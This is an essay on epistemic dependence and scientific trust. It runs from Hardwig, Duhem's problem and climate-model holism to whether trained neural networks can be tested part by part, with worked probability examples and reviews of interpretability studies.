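# Why people trust scientific theories they cannot fully check, and whether learned predictors can earn the same trust

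## Relying on what one cannot check

Most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer have never examined the evidence for it. That evidence includes surveys that followed smokers and non-smokers for many years, chemical analyses of tobacco smoke, experiments on animals, and statistical work to rule out other explanations. Even an epidemiologist who ran one of the surveys relied on pathologists for the diagnoses and probably could not repeat the chemistry. Philosophers call it epistemic dependence when a person relies on others for a belief because they have evidence that the person lacks. Social epistemologists, who study how people come to know things through one another, ask when such dependence is reasonable. The same question now applies to computer models. Scientists, doctors and forecasters rely on models whose rules no person wrote down, and often nobody can explain why a model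 gave a particular answer.

### Hardwig's argument

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) listed things he believed without having evidence for them, starting with the belief about smoking. His argument concerns an expert, A, a layperson, B, and some claim, p.

1. A has evidence for p. B has none, but has good reasons to believe that A carried out the inquiry that yields such evidence.
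2. B's reasons are about A. They add nothing to the case for p, which is as strong after B hears of A as it was before. A chain of appeals to authority must therefore end with somebody who holds the evidence.
3. B often cannot escape the dependence. B may lack the training to do the inquiry, to judge it, or even to follow it. Hardwig, who struggled with first-year calculus, doubted that any amount of effort would give him the evidence for relativity.
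4. B's belief is rational all the same. Otherwise most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and individuals would become less rational as their culture came to know more.
5. Experts depend on one another in the same way, even inside their own fields.

For the last step Hardwig used a particle physics paper with 99 authors. According to William Bugg, one of the physicists, the team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and another 50 collecting data, then split into five regional groups to go through more than two million pictures, and isolated 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was obtained. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require.

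Suppose one physicist has the evidence for one premise, a colleague has the evidence for another, and a third sees that the two together imply a result p but has checked neither. Hardwig saw two answers to the question of who knows p. Either a person can know p without having the evidence, perhaps without fully understanding p, or only the community knows it. He left the choice to the reader, though he thought the communal answer might be easier to accept because it keeps the old idea that a knower must have the evidence. One could also deny that collaborative science yields knowledge at all, but he found that unattractive.

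Some philosophers think the dilemma is avoidable. As Miller and Freiman recount in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, Jonathan Adler, Elizabeth Fricker and Alvin Goldman reply that B usually has indirect evidence: several sources report the same thing, the informants seem sincere and competent, and similar experts have made true predictions before. Boaz Miller defends Hardwig by comparing two cases in which a scientist accepts a colleague's report. The colleague's data are sound in one case and defective in the other. The scientist has the same indirect evidence in both but gains knowledge only when the data are sound, so part of what makes the difference must lie outside the scientist's mind. Both sides seem partly right, since an expert's word does make p more probable for B, but how much more depends on work B has not seen. Hardwig's fourth step shows that a ban on deference would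 condemn nearly everyone, but it does not show that any particular act of deference is well placed, and he granted that a careful layperson can still fall for a fraud.

### People, instruments and the grounds for relying on them

Philosophers commonly separate trust from mere reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* traces the usual test to Annette Baier: a person we trust can betray us, but a thing we rely on, such as an alarm clock, can only disappoint us. Trusting someone means counting on both their competence and their willingness, and a clock has only something like competence. An expert can lie or be careless, but can also admit doubt, explain a decision and answer for a mistake.

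Many philosophers hold that science needs trust in this moral sense, since collaborators cannot recheck everything they receive from one another. On the account that Koskinen (2023) reconstructs in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, this arrangement can include instruments as long as someone trustworthy understands the instrument and takes responsibility for it. Koskinen and *Of Opaque Oracles* disagree about whether a model that nobody understands breaks the arrangement. Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, denies that scientists need to trust even each other. In his terms, scientists trust colleagues when they assume that those colleagues have good reasons for what they report, and rely on them when they assume only that they can have such reasons and try to. For example, a baseball manager relies on a hitter who will miss more often than not. Reliance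 in Machery's sense is still an attitude toward people, because a clock does not try to do anything. Like trust, it requires evidence of competence and intention.

Rolin's *Trust in Science* examines five kinds of evidence that Goldman proposed laypeople could use to judge experts, and finds a difficulty with each. A layperson can watch how well rival experts answer one another, but debating skill can be bought. The number of experts on each side means little if most of them defer to one person. Asking other experts raises the question of whether to trust those experts. Interests and biases are hard for an outsider to detect, although financial ties are a fair warning sign. A past record helps only someone who can tell what counted as a success. Elizabeth Anderson's suggestions are easier to apply. A layperson can look up experts' qualifications and publications, and be wary of anyone who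 evades peer review, refuses to share data, or keeps repeating claims that others have refuted.

Researchers have more to go on than laypeople because they can question a colleague about the method and compare the answer with what they already know. Susann Wagenknecht's study of research groups, which Rolin cites, found that researchers seldom accept a result on personal trust alone. Wagenknecht calls a scientist's dependence translucent if the scientist could check the work but has left it to others, and opaque if the scientist lacks the expertise. A layperson's dependence is nearly always opaque, so whether it is reasonable depends on checking by others. It is reasonable to accept the consensus on smoking because people who were able to find errors had the chance and a motive to look. But Rolin points out that scientists leave many results unrepeated, because repeating them takes time and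 new results do more for a career.

### Making and testing a learned predictor

A learned predictor is a model whose rule for turning inputs into outputs was fitted to data. Most of those under discussion are neural networks. In *Computer simulations, machine learning and the Laplacean demon*, Boge and Grünke describe one that physicists built to sort particle collisions. It used quantities such as the momenta of the debris to classify each collision as either involving a hypothetical heavy particle or being ordinary background.

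The makers start with examples whose right answers they know, in this case because they had simulated the collisions themselves. The network is a series of layers of simple units. In a common design, each unit multiplies every number it receives by an adjustable weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero if it is not. At first the weights are arbitrary and the outputs worthless. Training consists of measuring the error on some examples, calculating for each weight how the error would change if the weight rose a little, and moving the weight the other way:

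new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

A very simple predictor multiplies its input by a single weight. If the weight is 1, the input is 2 and the right answer is 6, the output is 2, which is too low by 4. If the error is half the squared difference, its slope with respect to the weight is (2 − 6) × 2 = −8. A step size of 0.1 then raises the weight from 1 to 1.8 and the output from 2 to 3.6. For a larger predictor, a computer repeats this adjustment for all the weights over many examples.

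A network can fit its training examples by learning their accidental features, and then it does badly on new ones. Its makers therefore hold some examples back for testing. The physicists trained on 2.6 million simulated collisions, used 100,000 more to validate the training, and measured performance on another 500,000. The score on a held-out test set estimates how often the predictor will err on new cases, provided they resemble the test cases.

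### Visible weights, obscure reasoning

Anybody with the file can print out every weight in a network. That this explains so little is easiest to see in a tiny example. The following formula is a complete network with nine weights and constants (several of them 1 or 0, and so invisible here), which takes two inputs, each of them 0 or 1:

output = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

The output is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Few readers will see this at a glance, but they can check it by trying the four possible pairs of inputs. The collision network had five inner layers of 300 units each, with 360,000 weights between those layers and 300⁵, or about 2.4 trillion, routes through them. Nobody can try all its inputs or trace all its routes.

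*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the standard definition of this condition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know everything about it that matters for knowledge. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of this. Boge and Grünke add a stricter level, on which a process is fundamentally opaque if no agent of any nature could ever know it all. To distinguish essential from fundamental opacity, they borrow Laplace's demon, an imagined intelligence that can calculate vastly more than any human. The demon could follow every step of a network's training and use, so networks are not fundamentally opaque. Their opacity comes from human limits, and better tools or a good division of labour may reduce it.

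For Boge and Grünke, information is relevant to knowledge if it helps to justify accepting the output or gives insight into how the input led to it. A list of 360,000 numbers does neither by itself. Besides the size of a network, the origin of its weights is a problem. A programmer who writes a simulation chooses its parts for reasons, but no one chose the network's individual weights, and the finished weights carry no record of how they came about. Boge observes in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge* that even in small networks it is unclear at first what single units contribute. He adds that what the network has extracted from the data is also unknown. Experiments can sometimes give part of the answer. When physicists statistically erased the information about certain particle masses from collision data, a network could no longer sort the collisions, which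 indicates that it had been using those masses.

Users may also be unable to see into a model for more ordinary reasons, such as corporate or state secrecy or their own lack of technical training (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026, *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*). Disclosure and teaching can remove these obstacles, but they would not make a large network easy to follow, even for the people who built it.

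### Oracle use and the worth of one answer

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, imagine an oracle that answers any question correctly but gives no reasons. They say people would use it, and should. The thought experiment assumes the answers are correct, which is in doubt with a real predictor. Oracle use here means acting on a system's answers without being able to check each one. For example, Boge puts the number of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the folded shapes of proteins, at over 200 million, while scientists have established roughly 300,000 by experiment. This definition excludes a system whose answers come with a proof that people can verify, even if its workings are obscure.

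Hardwig's chain ends at a person who has evidence for p and whom others can question, which is also why Heidari and Mohseni think dependence on a human expert is acceptable. When a learned predictor is used as an oracle, the chain ends at people who have evidence about the predictor, such as its score on a test set, but who may have none about p. Users also get weaker warning signs. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, notes that AI systems do not hesitate or doubt themselves as a human authority might. Many do attach a confidence score, but its accuracy must be checked too. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) points out that users may take the output of systems that write fluent prose as testimony. They may then extend to a machine the habits they formed with people.

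How far should a single answer move someone who cannot check it? Bayes' rule gives the general form of the reply. Write H for a hypothesis and E for the evidence, here the predictor's answer:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

P(H) is the probability of the hypothesis before the answer arrives, and P(H given E), the posterior, is its probability afterwards. Suppose a predictor flags 90% of toxic compounds and 5% of harmless ones. In a batch of 1,000 compounds of which 100 are toxic, it flags 90 toxic and 45 harmless ones, so a flagged compound is toxic with probability 90/135, or two thirds. If only 10 of the 1,000 are toxic, the same predictor, with the same error rates, flags 9 toxic and about 50 harmless ones, and the probability falls to roughly 15%.

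The calculation depends on the 90% and 5% rates being accurate, and someone using the predictor as an oracle needs a reason to think they hold for the compounds now in question. In science, there are four main grounds for that kind of confidence. Modular testability means that investigators can test the parts of a theory or model separately and so trace a failure to the faulty part. Independent replication means getting the same result again by a method that does not share the first method's likely errors. Derivation from principles means reaching a prediction by valid reasoning from well-supported laws or mechanisms. A track record is the tally of past successes and failures on cases whose outcomes became known.

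## Testing a theory part by part

A scientific prediction usually depends on several assumptions. When it fails, at least one of them must be wrong, but the failure alone does not show which. The French physicist Pierre Duhem emphasized this in the early 1900s, and philosophers call it Duhem's problem. The problem matters to people who rely on science without checking it, because a false assumption can remain for a long time in a theory that scientists can test only as a whole.

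### Neptune and Vulcan

Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, illustrates the argument with Newton's physics. Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravity do not by themselves imply that a planet will appear at any particular place. Astronomers have to add auxiliary assumptions, for example that only gravity acts on the planets and that the Sun is far heavier than they are. Write T for the theory, A for the auxiliary assumptions and O for the predicted observation:

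1. If T and A are both true, O will occur.
2. O does not occur.
3. So T and A are not both true.

When a prediction drawn from several hypotheses fails, Duhem wrote, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed." Gillies thinks a few hypotheses escape this problem. Kepler's first law, for instance, is that each planet moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and enough observed positions off the ellipse would refute it directly.

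In the early 1840s Uranus, then the most distant known planet, was not following the orbit astronomers had calculated. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory and changed an auxiliary assumption, the number of planets. They calculated the mass and position an unseen planet would need to pull Uranus off course. In 1846 observers found Neptune 52 arcminutes, a little under one degree, from the predicted position.

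Le Verrier tried the same approach with Mercury. The point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun was shifting slightly faster than predicted. In 1898 Simon Newcomb put the excess at about 41 arcseconds a century, give or take 2. Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the Sun, but nobody could find it. In 1915 Einstein proposed replacing Newton's theory with general relativity, which implied an excess of about 43 arcseconds. So the fault lay in A for Uranus and in T for Mercury, although the two anomalies had looked much alike.

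Duhem thought scientists settle such cases by "good sense". He discussed Foucault's finding that light travels more slowly in water than in air, as the wave theory of light predicted and the particle theory did not. A defender of the particle theory could still have saved it by changing an auxiliary assumption. Jean-Baptiste Biot had been doing this for years, but he gave up after Foucault's result, and Duhem thought holding out longer would have been unreasonable. But good sense is a weak guarantee for outsiders. Duhem had written that even the law of gravity was provisional, yet in 1915 he dismissed relativity as a product of the German mind's disrespect for reality.

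Duhem's position is a form of holism, the thesis that evidence bears on a whole group of hypotheses and never on one alone. Duhem was writing about physics, and the philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the thesis to all of science.

### Dividing the blame by probability

Logic treats T and A alike, but investigators seldom find them equally credible, and Bayesian reasoning uses that difference. Hartmann (2024) recalls that John Dorling proposed a solution of this kind in 1979.

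Suppose that T has a probability of 0.9, A has a probability of 0.6, and the two are independent. The failed prediction rules out only the combination "T and A", and it is equally likely under each of the other three combinations. "T and A" had a probability of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the other three had a total probability of 0.46. Dividing each of their probabilities by 0.46 makes them add up to 1 again. The last two columns repeat the calculation, assuming separate tests had first raised the probability of A to 0.99.

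| Combination | Before failure, A at 0.6 | After failure | Before failure, A at 0.99 | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T true, A true | 0.54 | 0 | 0.891 | 0 |
| T true, A false | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.009 | 0.08 |
| T false, A true | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.099 | 0.91 |
| T false, A false | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

In the first case T falls only from 0.9 to about 0.78, while A drops from 0.6 to about 0.13. In the second case A stays above 0.9 and T collapses to about 0.08. The general formula is:

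P(T after the failure) = P(T) × (1 − P(A)) ÷ (1 − P(T) × P(A))

A doubtful auxiliary assumption can therefore protect a theory from failed tests for a long time. After three failures in a row, each involving a new auxiliary assumption with a probability of 0.6, T would still have a probability of about 0.37. Testing the auxiliary assumption separately makes a test of the whole more informative, because a single failure lowers the probability of T far more if scientists have already found the assumption sound.

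The remaining combinations often do not make the failure equally likely. General relativity implied an excess of roughly the size Newcomb had reported for Mercury, whereas the bare idea that some auxiliary assumption was wrong implied no particular size. If the failure is ten times as likely when T is false as when only A is false, the probability of T falls to about 0.26, even with A at 0.6.

Critics object that the answer depends on the probabilities people start with. Someone who gives A a probability of 0.6 and someone who gives it 0.99 will reach opposite conclusions about what to blame, and both will have calculated correctly. Mayo (1997), in *Response to Howson and Laudan*, gives the example of Oliver Lodge, a physicist who was a staunch Newtonian when astronomers first measured the bending of starlight near the Sun. With suitable degrees of belief, Lodge could have blamed some unknown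 lens-like effect and kept Newton's law. Mayo argues that how strongly somebody believes a hypothesis doesn't show whether the belief is warranted. This objection is fair when starting probabilities come from conviction alone, but it is weaker when the probability of A summarises tests that others can inspect.

### Testing assumptions in other settings

The search for Vulcan tested the list of known planets separately from Newton's law of gravity, because an astronomer can look for a planet near the Sun without assuming that the law is exactly right. Each failure to find one made it more likely that the list was complete and that the error in Mercury's predicted orbit came from the law. A similar search to explain the orbit of Uranus found Neptune, which showed that the list had been incomplete.

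Clark Glymour described a related strategy called bootstrapping. Investigators use their data and one part of a theory to calculate a quantity that appears in another part. They then check whether the calculated values fit that second part, in a test it could have failed. Different data may later test the part they first assumed.

Mayo argues that scientists can often find the faulty assumption without controlling every factor in an experiment. A distorted telescope mirror, for example, shifts the images of stars in a different pattern than gravity does, so scientists can use the pattern of an anomaly to identify its source. They can also estimate how much of an effect a known factor could cause and subtract it. If several explanations remain, they can compare how severely each has been tested, where a severe test is one that the explanation would probably have failed if it were false.

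Laudan (1997) agreed with Mayo that the Bayesian treatment did not solve Duhem's problem, but thought Mayo risked solving a different one. Mayo replied that Laudan had replaced the question of which assumption is at fault with the question of which large theory scientists should prefer. Wheeler, in *Error Statistics and Duhem's Problem*, denied that anyone had a well-developed solution. Wheeler may be right that there is no general method. But to rely on a particular theory, people need only have tested the assumptions behind it in enough other settings for its failures to count against it.

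They need not have shown those assumptions to be strictly true, either. Dethier, in *How to do things with theory*, compares auxiliary assumptions to instruments, which users judge by their reliability for a given task. Newton and Huygens disagreed about gravity, and their theories implied different shapes for the Earth. To test them, investigators measured how long a pendulum had to be to swing once a second at different places. They inferred the strength of gravity from this formula:

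acceleration = 4π² × length ÷ period²

The formula is false because it ignores the width of the swing. The error is small for narrow swings. A pendulum that swings 5 degrees to either side takes about 0.05% longer than the formula predicts, and one that swings 40 degrees takes about 3% longer. So Huygens told his experimenters to keep the swings small. Dethier concludes that a false assumption can support a sound test. But the users have to know when the assumption stops being reliable, and here they knew because they understood what the formula left out.

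### Parts that cannot be tested alone

These replies assume that scientists can detach an assumption from the theory and test it elsewhere. Boge (2025), in *Rethinking Holism and Underdetermination*, argues that this is impossible for some claims in broad theories. The main example is Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism. They imply that fields of a certain kind exist, and they specify how those fields relate to electric currents. These two claims yield predictions only together. A physicist can't predict the reading near a wire from the existence of the fields alone, or from the relations without an account of what they relate. Boge finds something similar in geology, where the pattern of earthquakes is evidence for tectonic plates only when combined with claims about how the plates move.

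If a hypothesis h implies a claim c, then c is true whenever h is true, so h can never be more probable than c. Evidence that doesn't raise the probability of c therefore can't raise the probability of h above c's original probability, no matter how much of it we collect.

An example adapted from one of Boge's proofs shows how h can rise while c stays put. Imagine 100 equally probable situations. The claim c is true in 40 of them, and h is true in 30 of those 40. The evidence occurs in 50 situations:

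- 20 of the 30 in which h is true
- none of the 10 in which c is true and h is false
- 30 of the 60 in which c is false

The evidence should raise the probability of h from 0.3 to 20/50, or 0.4. It leaves the probability of c at 0.4, so h cannot become more probable unless c does.

Since the ceiling is a theorem, the dispute is about how often evidence leaves the probability of part of a theory unchanged. In the example, the evidence occurs in half the situations where c is true and half the situations where c is false, so it doesn't change the probability of c. A successful rival theory without c can have the same effect, because it makes the evidence likely even if c is false. Boge thinks the history of science is full of such rivals. Quantum electrodynamics accounts for everything that supported the classical theory of electromagnetism, but replaces the classical fields with something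 else. Newer versions of plate tectonics allow the plates to deform. Boge concludes that a broad hypothesis is typically no more credible than its least credible part was before the evidence came in.

Scientific realists, who hold that successful theories are at least roughly true, can argue that the parts of a theory deserve credit for the success of the whole. Boge accepts this for a given part only if no rival without that part does equally well. When no such rival is known, his case depends on his expectation, based on past episodes, that one will turn up. Realists can also restrict their belief to the parts that survive when one theory replaces another, such as the form of Maxwell's equations, which survived the change to quantum theory. Boge replies that without an account of the fields, this form again predicts nothing, so realists must count its survival as evidence in itself. Some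 philosophers do count such facts about the history of research as evidence. Richard Dawid and colleagues, for example, argue that a theory gains support when scientists have looked for alternatives and found none. Boge thinks such facts are a reason to use and develop a theory but not to believe it.

He still regards the predictive success of theories in particular domains as an excellent reason to trust them as practical instruments. People who need predictions only for familiar conditions can therefore accept his whole argument. It is more of a problem for people who expect a theory to work in untried conditions because they believe its parts are true.

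### Watchmakers and climate models

Engineers build complicated things from units that they can check separately. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrated the advantage with a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches had 1,000 parts each. Phone calls kept interrupting them, and an unfinished assembly fell to pieces as soon as its maker put it down. Tempus assembled each watch in one go. Hora put together stable units of ten parts, joined ten of these into a larger unit, and joined ten of the larger units into a watch. If the chance of an interruption is 1 in 100 for each part, Tempus finishes about one attempt in 23,000, while Hora finishes nine units out of ten. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per watch. According to course notes from MIT, he made an error in the calculation, and the correct figure is about 2,000.

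The parable is about building, but engineers check complex systems in much the same way. They test each module, then join the modules and test the result. Lenhard (2016), in *Holism, or the Erosion of Modularity*, argues that large computer simulations do not fit this pattern, with climate models as a leading case. A climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into a grid and calculates how air, water and heat move between the cells. Much of what happens in a cloud is too small for the grid, so modellers add a sub-model that estimates the overall effect of clouds. Such a sub-model typically has more than two dozen adjustable numbers, most with no clear physical meaning. Modellers tune these until the whole model matches observations, such as the average cloud cover in the tropics.

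Tuning can hide errors by making them cancel. Suppose one sub-model makes the simulated planet 2 degrees too warm and another makes it 2 degrees too cool. The overall temperature is right, but correcting only the first sub-model would make it 2 degrees too cool. Lenhard notes that a new cloud scheme based on better theory may need years of development and must then compete with a well-tuned predecessor.

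Kludges cause similar trouble. These are clumsy software fixes that work, often for reasons nobody fully understands. In one laboratory, Lenhard found chemical engineers adding code with no theoretical justification to compensate for faults in commercial software whose code they could not see. Later code comes to depend on such fixes, which makes them risky to remove.

Lenhard and Winsberg (2010) argued in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism* that evidence bears on a complex climate model only as a whole, so it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to say how much each sub-model contributes to the model's successes and failures. The sub-models interact while the simulation runs, so testing the cloud scheme alone does not show how it will behave inside the full model. In his later article, Lenhard takes a milder view. He treats holism as a matter of degree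 and grants that disciplined programmers could in principle keep their code modular, though deadlines and borrowed software make this difficult in practice.

### Tracing errors in climate models

O'Loughlin, in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, replies that climate scientists regularly trace errors to particular parts, often by comparing models with one another. In 1995 Peter Gleckler and colleagues examined 15 models whose results implied different flows of heat through the oceans. In some models, the heat in much of the Southern Hemisphere flowed the wrong way. They suspected the clouds, because earlier comparisons had shown that models disagreed about how clouds affect incoming and outgoing radiation. They tested this by replacing the models' figures for this effect with figures based on observations. The test could have counted against their suspicion, but the heat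 then flowed in the right direction.

A more recent case concerns climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Several models that contributed to the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave values above the range that earlier work supported. According to *Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022), a conference talk, scientists replaced sub-models one at a time and measured how the sensitivity changed. They concluded that the new treatment of clouds was the likely cause. O'Loughlin describes a related investigation at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, whose model came out too warm when scientists gave it new emissions data. They ran it nearly 300 times in different configurations before identifying the parts that produce clouds as the main source of the excess warmth.

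The sensitivity case also gives Lenhard and Winsberg some support. The new cloud schemes were more realistic than the old ones but made the sensitivity less realistic. *Fixing High-ECS Models* raises the possibility that a repair to the clouds works only because of compensating errors elsewhere in the model.

Replacing one part shows how much difference it makes while the others stay the same, but this may not give it a fixed share of the error. Suppose a model's output is the product of two numbers that should both be 1, but the first is 2 and the second is 3, so the output is 6. Correcting the first number lowers the output by 3 if the second is still wrong, but by only 1 if the second has already been corrected. The first number's share of the error therefore depends on the order of correction, but someone repairing the model doesn't need to know that share to see that both numbers are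 wrong. O'Loughlin's examples show that scientists can often find out which parts need attention, and Lenhard and Winsberg's argument does not rule that out.

O'Loughlin attributes much of the remaining difficulty to how scientists organise the comparisons. In 1979 the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed changing only one thing at a time as a "first law" of climate modelling. The large comparisons that began in 1989 could not follow it. The first involved 31 groups, whose models differed in many ways at once, and each group understood mainly its own model. Smaller comparisons have done better. One study of four models traced a difference in their ozone results to a single model that omitted certain chemical reactions on the surface of airborne particles. O'Loughlin suggests that modellers keep a shared list of past errors and how they found them, and that before looking at new results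 they write down which errors they expect.

Even with such a list, modellers can make this kind of diagnosis only if they know which code represents clouds or ozone chemistry, and the makers of a trained network don't know what its individual weights represent.

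## Can a trained network be tested part by part?

To test a trained network part by part, investigators must first find parts that meet three conditions. Each part must have a function that the other parts do not share. Investigators must know its interface, meaning what it passes to other parts and how they use it. Tests of the parts must also predict what the whole network will do, including on inputs nobody has tried.

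The nine-weight network described earlier meets all of these conditions. Its formula was:

output = max(0, x₁ + x₂) − 2 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

One unit counts how many inputs are 1, and the other detects when both are. Someone who had tested each unit alone could work out the output for every pair of inputs. If the network wrongly gave 2 when both inputs were 1, they would know to check the detector or its weight of −2.

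In larger networks, investigators know the interface only in a physical sense. Current language models are mostly transformers, which consist of layers of attention heads and neurons. Attention heads move information between positions in a text, and the neurons transform it at each position. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain, every component adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, and later components read from that total:

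stream after a layer = starting values + everything the components have added so far

Investigators can record or delete any component's contribution. But they have no specification of what the numbers mean, and a component can use the output of any earlier component. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) describes the goal as a divide-and-conquer approach, in which understanding each part adds up to understanding the whole. Complete knowledge of the low-level components does not provide that understanding of the whole.

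### Functions spread across neurons

The single neuron is the obvious part to test, but neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. A neuron would be easy to interpret if it became active only for the word "blue", and if changing its activity made the model more or less likely to write about blue things. A common explanation for the overlap is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

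Suppose two functions have strengths a and b, and two neurons carry both:

neuron 1 = a + b
neuron 2 = a − b

If one neuron outputs a + b and the other a − b, switching off either damages both the function that uses a and the function that uses b. Subtracting the neurons' average, a, from each leaves b and −b, which removes the first function and keeps the second intact. The functions are separate, but each lies along a direction that combines the two neurons.

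In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for such directions in small recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next. Each network had 256 units and had learned 11 tasks from neuroscience. Two of these tasks require no computation in common. In one, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other, it had to report which of two stimuli was stronger.

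The researchers assigned part of the network's activity to each task, erased one part while the network was running, and measured accuracy on both tasks. They were looking for what neuroscientists call a double dissociation, where damage to one part impairs only one function and damage to another part impairs only the other. Their index is:

index = smaller intended drop in accuracy − larger unintended drop (or 0 if this is negative)

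For example, suppose erasing one part lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on its own task and 10 on the other, while erasing the second part lowers it by 50 on its own task and 5 on the other. The index is then 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

They divided the activity by units, by directions after a rotation, and by directions after a more general linear map that could also stretch and skew the space. They did this for two kinds of network, which differ in the function that turns a unit's summed input into its output.

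| Division of the activity | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| General linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh networks, even the best grouping of neurons found by a search scored only 0.08. Someone who examined only neurons would have concluded that these networks had no separate parts.

A flexible map might create a separation that was not in the network, so Saha and colleagues ran controls on other networks, which judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. The learned maps scored 0.26 on average, compared with about 0.001 for random maps that stretched the space just as much and 0.01 for maps fitted to shuffled answers. This is good evidence that the separation was already in the networks.

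But the result depends heavily on the choice of tasks. When one task was a version of the other with a delay added, or when both used the same comparison, the index never rose above about 0.05. The abilities of a frontier language model probably overlap much more than the two unrelated tasks did. The researchers also knew which two functions they were looking for and had correct answers for both, whereas someone looking for an unknown fault has neither advantage.

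They also studied language models, the largest of which was GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They separated grammar from meaning in these models and checked whether sentences with the same structure were close together in one subspace and sentences with the same meaning in another, but they did not erase anything. This shows that the information can be separated, but not that the model uses it separately. In their motion-and-colour networks, for example, a single direction accounted for 77% of the variation in the motion signal, yet erasing it changed accuracy by less than 0.5%.

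### Splitting a classifier by class

Separate parts of a network are of limited use if they can't be recombined. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) tested recombination in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, using classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed list of classes. They made a reduced copy of the network for each class. Each copy scores how well an input fits its class, and the combined system picks the class with the highest score.

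Average accuracy is a poor check on such a split because most inputs are easy. The researchers therefore looked at inputs near the boundary between classes, which they took to be the 20% where the original network's two highest scores were closest. A split passed if it met these conditions:

- Near the boundary, the recombined copies disagreed with the original network on at most 10% of inputs.
- For any two copies, at most half of the units found in either one were in both.
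- Every copy was at least 30% smaller than the original.

Without the limits on overlap and size, a set of complete copies would pass without isolating anything. One existing pruning method came close to this, producing copies that disagreed with the original on only 1% of boundary inputs but overlapped by 99%.

Lee and colleagues made their own copies by training a mask that deleted half the units, without changing the weights. To train it, they used extra inputs very close to the boundary, which they found by altering examples until the predicted class changed and then narrowing down the point of change.

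The researchers conclude that language models largely keep their decisions under this treatment while vision models often do not. The evidence for the claim about language models is thin. They tested one small language model, BERT-small, on two tasks. It passed when sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 classes, with 5.2% disagreement and a maximum overlap of 36%, but failed when sorting news stories into four classes, with 21% disagreement. Two image classifiers, ResNet-34 and DeiT-small, failed in every configuration. Their copies kept the original decisions only when they were nearly identical to one another. The researchers suggest that image networks spread the information about each class over features that many classes share.

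Even the successful split would be hard to test part by part. Disagreement for individual copies ranged from under 2% to 51%, and the combined classifier did well because other copies made up for the bad ones. Testing the worst copy alone would have misrepresented the whole, much as compensating errors elsewhere in a climate model can make a sub-model look fine or faulty. Success was also judged by agreement with the original network, so a split that reproduced all of the network's mistakes would pass.

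It is unclear how to extend the method to frontier models. A language model chooses each piece of text from tens of thousands of possibilities, and making a copy for each would be impractical. The copies also would not match the parts that investigators most want to test, such as whatever the model uses to do arithmetic or recall a date.

### What investigators can verify in a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations. A typical result is a circuit, a set of components and connections that investigators believe produces some behaviour. In their survey of the field, Barez and colleagues recommend testing a circuit by removing it, and then by removing everything else:

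necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit ÷ normal performance)
sufficiency = performance with only the circuit ÷ normal performance

If a model scores 80% on a task when intact, 20% with the circuit removed and 72% with only the circuit left, the circuit's necessity is 0.75 and its sufficiency is 0.9. Investigators should also check that removing the circuit leaves other behaviours mostly unchanged.

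A proposed circuit can fail these tests, so passing them is evidence that it contributes to the behaviour on the inputs tried. But networks often contain backups. If two circuits can each do a job alone, removing either one changes nothing, so both get a necessity of zero, even though removing both would badly damage performance.

There may also be several good explanations of the same behaviour. In experiments on small networks, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found multiple circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and multiple algorithms that matched the same network equally well. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of a model. He ran 15,840 combinations of analysis settings, all from published implementations, on one task in the language model GPT-2 small. Of these, 7,561 produced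 a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. He then turned each circuit into a short claim about its size and location, and two analyses disagreed on the claim 73% of the time. The most common claim placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late ones.

Some of this disagreement came from differences in circuit size. When Mahale compared only the locations of circuits of the same size, the rate fell to 27%, against 38% for random circuits. So the analyses did better than chance, but not well enough for an auditor to rely on just one of them. He tested only one model on one task, and results for larger models could be better or worse.

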